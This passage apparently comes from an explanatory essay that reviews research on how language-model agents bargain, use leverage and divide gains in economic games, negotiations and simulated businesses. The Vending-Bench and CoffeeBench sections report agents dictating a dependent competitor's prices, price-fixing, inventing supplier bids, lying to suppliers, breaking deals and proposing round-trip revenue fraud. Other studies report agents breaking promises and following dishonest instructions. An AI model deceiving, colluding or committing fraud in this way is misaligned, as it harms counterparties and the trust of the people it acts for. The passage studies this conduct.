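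The researchers also had 300 pairs play ten rounds. The average offer fell from 40.0 points in the first round to 26.9 in the last. Refusals rose to 19 per cent in the seventh round, then fell to about 2 per cent. Proposers therefore earned about 72 points on average in the last round, compared with at most 60 from an offer of 40. A proposer who thought 40 points fair would have no reason to offer less just because partners began accepting less. Guan and colleagues note that people behave similarly in repeated games, so the models may have copied a human habit of testing how little a partner will take.

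The trust game in the same study is a better test of restraint, because the second player can keep everything without risking refusal. The first player had $10 and could send any part of it to the second, who received three times that amount and chose how much to return. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, returned more than the first player had sent at most transfer levels. A selfish player would return nothing in a single anonymous game. But the model was playing the role of a person with a given age, education and income, and it might behave differently when buying parts for a company.

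*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses ultimatum games to estimate Fehr and Schmidt's measures of inequity aversion, α for being behind and β for being ahead. The game was run 100 times at each stake, from 2 to 10. The paper estimates α from the lowest offers that responders accepted and β from the average offer. It compares these estimates with typical human values, which it takes to be 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β.

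The estimate of β is hard to interpret because a high average offer may only reflect a good guess about refusals. A proposer with a β of 0 would still offer 8 of 24 points to partners who refused as often as people do. Offers in the dictator game, where partners cannot refuse, would give a cleaner estimate. Very small stakes also leave few choices, since a proposer with 2 points can offer only 0, 1 or 2.

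### Instructions to pursue one's own gain

A model's restraint can depend on its instructions, and not only in the ultimatum games that Albayaydh and Zhao reviewed.

In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*, Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025) studied instructions in repeated exchange. Three agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, each received 15 units of a different resource per round. One unit was worth 1 point, a set of two different resources 4 points and a set of all three 9 points, so all three could gain by trading. The agents negotiated and then decided separately what to hand over, which allowed them to break their promises.

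One version of the prompt told the agents to maximise their own gains, and another told them to seek mutual benefit. The selfish agents broke more promises, mostly by delivering less than they had agreed, and finished with 300 points on average, compared with 343 for the cooperative ones. Retaliation probably explains much of the difference. In the main experiment, agents cut later exchanges by a third after a small breach and by 97 per cent after a large one. They also broke more promises in the last rounds, when partners had little time to respond.

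The prompts therefore made the agents greedy, but the agents did not benefit from it. However, every agent in a group had the same instructions, and a single selfish agent among cooperative ones might have done better.

### Bargaining with unequal leverage

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (*LLM Rationalis?*, 2025) had two copies of the same model negotiate the sale of a house. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept as little as $225,000, leaving $10,000 to divide. In some versions, the prompt gave one side a good alternative and plenty of time, or a poor alternative and little time. The study appeared in December 2025 but used four older OpenAI models. The table shows the median price, in thousands of dollars, when the prompts included details about the house and the neighbourhood.

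| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

If the models had used their leverage, strong sellers would have got more than weak ones, and strong buyers would have paid less than weak ones. Only GPT-4.1 mini's buyers fit this pattern, paying $3,800 less when they were strong. The strong sellers of o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, got $8,700 less than its weak ones. As a buyer, o4-mini conceded fastest when it had the advantage.

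GPT-4.1 nano was a partial exception. It held to its offers more firmly in the stronger position than in the weaker one (0.71 versus 0.54 on a scale where 1 is most rigid), although its prices stayed the same. When the researchers removed the details about the house, this pattern reversed (0.24 in the stronger position and 0.74 in the weaker one).

Fairness does not explain why the strong side often took so little. An even split would have put prices near $230,000, where pairs of people settled when neither side had an advantage. Many deals ended at $225,000 or $235,000, which gave one side the whole $10,000 between those prices. GPT-4o mini's buyers got all of it even when the seller was strong. The study has no human results for the unequal versions, so people might not have used the leverage much better than the models did.

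These models might still have used their power in an exchange network. A model in A's position in the three-person line would only have to accept the higher of its two partners' bids, whereas the model in the house sale has to work out the value of an alternative described in one sentence of the prompt.

Older models also conceded readily when nobody had a structural advantage. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also tested a program that estimated how much the other players valued each item and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. Players traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each group contained only one kind of player.

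Suppose one player values a blue chip at 90 cents, another values it at 20 cents, and both value a green chip at 50 cents. If the first player trades one green chip for two blue ones, that player gains $1.30 and the other gains 10 cents. If the first player gives two green chips instead, they gain 80 and 60 cents. The program proposed trades more like the first one, which other players often refused. The language models proposed trades more like the second, which their partners usually accepted.

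In the version with three colours, GPT-4o groups achieved 62 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 59 per cent for groups of people. The program's groups achieved 74 to 80 per cent across the versions. These are group totals, so the program's hard bargaining did not stop its groups from trading profitably. Since the experimenters assigned chips and values at random, the language models' concessions seem to be a general habit.

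### Seeing an advantage and using it

A model in the stronger position may leave points to its partner because it does not notice that it could take them, because it bargains badly, or because it chooses not to. To tell these apart, an experimenter could ask the model for the fewest points its partner would accept. A wrong answer would suggest that the model does not see its advantage. If the answer is right but the model's share stays low, the experimenter could tell it to maximise its points. A large rise in its share would suggest that it had been holding back, while no rise would suggest that it bargains badly.

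*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that models bargain badly even when told what their partner values. In negotiations over several issues, the models described the partner's preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but this did not reliably get them better deals. They often offered something the partner valued without asking for what they themselves valued most in return. Opening offers influenced the final deal more than the two sides' preferences did. Requiring the models to state what they wanted in return for each concession made individual offers look more strategic but did not make the agreements more efficient.

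The models in Liang and Xu's experiment had less to work out, because their prompts gave the payoff formulas and the cost of delay. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, negotiated 9,840 supply contracts. Among the factors the researchers varied, the patience that the prompts assigned to each side explained 90 per cent of the variation in how the models divided the gains.

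Patience is a form of leverage, because the side that loses less by waiting can hold out for more. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers shows how much it can matter. If the first proposer values a point in the next round at δ₁ points now and the partner values it at δ₂, the first proposer gets this share of the gains:

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

When both values are 0.9, the first proposer gets 12.6 of 24 points. If the proposer's value rises to 0.95, its share rises to 16.6.

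Unlike most of the models in the house sale, the models in this experiment responded to unequal strength. They were newer, and their prompts stated each side's strength as a number that both sides knew. The two studies cannot show which of these differences mattered more.

A company can also tell its agent that delay costs less than it really does, so the agent bargains as if the company depended less on the deal. Liang and Xu found that choosing the stated cost well raised a company's payoff, but the best choice varied with the model and with whether the company was buying or selling.

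The split of the gains also depended on the model. When the same model played both sides, buyers got an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. More capable models mainly increased the total gains. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. A small supplier with a cheap agent could therefore lose money even if the buyer's agent was not trying to exploit it.

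Liang and Xu also describe Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of Anthropic employees. The more capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones. In Liang and Xu's own data, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5 mini reduced the buyer's share from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. The more capable model did not reliably have this advantage against models from other companies.

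### Positions in a network

No published experiment appears to have given language models different positions in an exchange network and measured how they divided the gains, as sociologists have done with people since the 1970s. Wang and colleagues' three agents had equal positions.

In Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, 100 agents answered questions or debated, and decided how strongly to connect with each other. Agents of types that were already prominent attracted more connections, and in some settings weaker models became more central than stronger ones. But the agents had no gains to divide, and being central in a network does not guarantee structural power. For example, the middle person in the five-person line is central but not powerful.

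An experiment with the three-person line would test the models playing B and C as much as the one playing A. If B and C conceded as readily as GPT-4o did, they might bid up A's share to 23 points sooner than people do. A's restraint would then affect the result only if A turned down better offers. Studies that pair two models cannot test this, because neither model competes with another for a partner.

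### Simulated businesses

Longer simulations give models more chances to gain power over each other and use it. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, several models, usually four, run competing vending-machine businesses at the same location for a simulated year. They set prices, buy stock, trade with each other and send emails. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instructions tell the models to run their businesses profitably and do not mention honesty or collusion.

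Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup. A business with an empty machine depends heavily on whoever has stock, so this is a clear case of power use. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, from May 2026, describes similar behaviour by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, which used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 did not do this, but it still took part in price-fixing, though less often than the earlier models.

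The behaviour returned in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model planned to sell wholesale to a competitor, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Emerson expected weaker actors to try to reduce their dependence on stronger ones, but here the model was trying to increase a competitor's dependence. It also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, which made it seem less dependent on that supplier.

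In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It also invented supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. B and C would be similarly tempted to break an agreement not to outbid each other.

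These incidents show that models sometimes seek power over a competitor and use it, but not how often they choose not to. Li and colleagues studied 20 simulated years with 13 models and classified 12.6 per cent of 2,583 emails as misconduct, meaning false claims, manipulation, price-fixing or threats. About 65 per cent of the misconduct emails contained false claims, many of which may have been mistakes. Of the emails with false claims, 131 had a record of the model's reasoning, and none of these records showed a clear intention to mislead.

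Li and colleagues found no evidence that more capable models exploited weaker ones more often. They did not directly compare structurally strong and weak businesses, but stock levels are a rough indicator of position, since a business that is running out depends more on its competitors. Models whose stock was in the lowest quarter had 1.58 times the odds of sending an email that involved misconduct, so the misconduct came, if anything, more from the dependent side. This result is less certain than the others because the effect shrank and lost statistical significance when models from other companies classified the emails.

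The odds that a model would misbehave towards a partner were also 1.65 times as high if that partner had recently misbehaved towards it. This would raise a misconduct rate of 12.6 per cent of emails to about 19 per cent.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated coffee supply chain with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. Each model ran the same roaster for 90 days under instructions to maximise net income, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. The table shows average results for some of the models and for a simple program with fixed rules. The profit margin is the share of sales revenue left after the cost of the goods.

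| Roaster run by | Net income | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | 8% |
| Simple program | $3,163 | 34% |

The roaster had the same alternatives in every run, so structural power does not explain the differences between models. The leading models sold at higher prices, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also paid much less for its supplies. A lower margin is not evidence of restraint, because a roaster that charges less may earn more in total. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a low margin and lost money, which suggests poor management rather than generosity.

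In another test, both roasters had a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so both could report more revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, although it had bargained for the highest margin in the main test. Other models often accepted. How hard a model bargained therefore did not predict whether it would join a fraud.

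An agent can also waste an advantage by failing to compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which agents for consumers deal with agents for restaurants, and tests whether the order of proposals affects the agents' choices. A consumer's agent that took the first acceptable proposal would gain nothing from competition among ten restaurants.

### People who face or employ AI agents

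Maximising agents leave people a share partly because people refuse low offers. In a 2003 brain-imaging study, Alan Sanfey and colleagues found that people refused unfair ultimatum offers from a computer less often than those from a person.

A modest fall in refusals would have little effect on an agent's best offer, but a larger one could lower it sharply. With the responders that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, a selfish proposer does best by offering 8 of 24 points, but the best offer drops to 1 once refusals fall below about half their usual rate. If people refused a machine only 40 per cent as often as they refuse a person, for example, an offer of 8 would earn the machine 15.4 points on average, while an offer of 1 would earn it 16.6.

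People may react differently to an AI agent that works for a company, because somebody profits from its low offers. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports how appropriate people found various choices in games where a language model could play for a person. In the dictator game, the estimated ratings rose from −0.75 for giving nothing to 0.78 for giving 5 points, an equal split, then fell to 0.37 for giving 7. In the ultimatum game, refusing an offer of nothing rated 0.48, while refusing an equal split rated −0.36. People therefore seem to apply familiar fairness norms to these games. But people give up nothing when they rate a refusal in a questionnaire, so the ratings do not show how often they would actually refuse a machine's offer.

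People may also behave worse when a machine acts for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. Nearly everyone was honest when reporting the rolls themselves. Many more cheated when they could give a machine a general goal, such as putting profit above accuracy, without telling it to lie. Language models were also more likely than human agents to follow plainly dishonest instructions.

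These experiments measured honesty, not how people divide gains with a weaker partner. But an owner who tells a buying agent to maximise profit is in a similar position, because the owner never has to propose a 23–1 split personally.

Owners also give their agents different instructions. Qian and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf. The results varied more than when people negotiated with each other directly. The results of an owner who favours equal splits and one who favours hard bargains could therefore differ more if they use agents than if they negotiate themselves.
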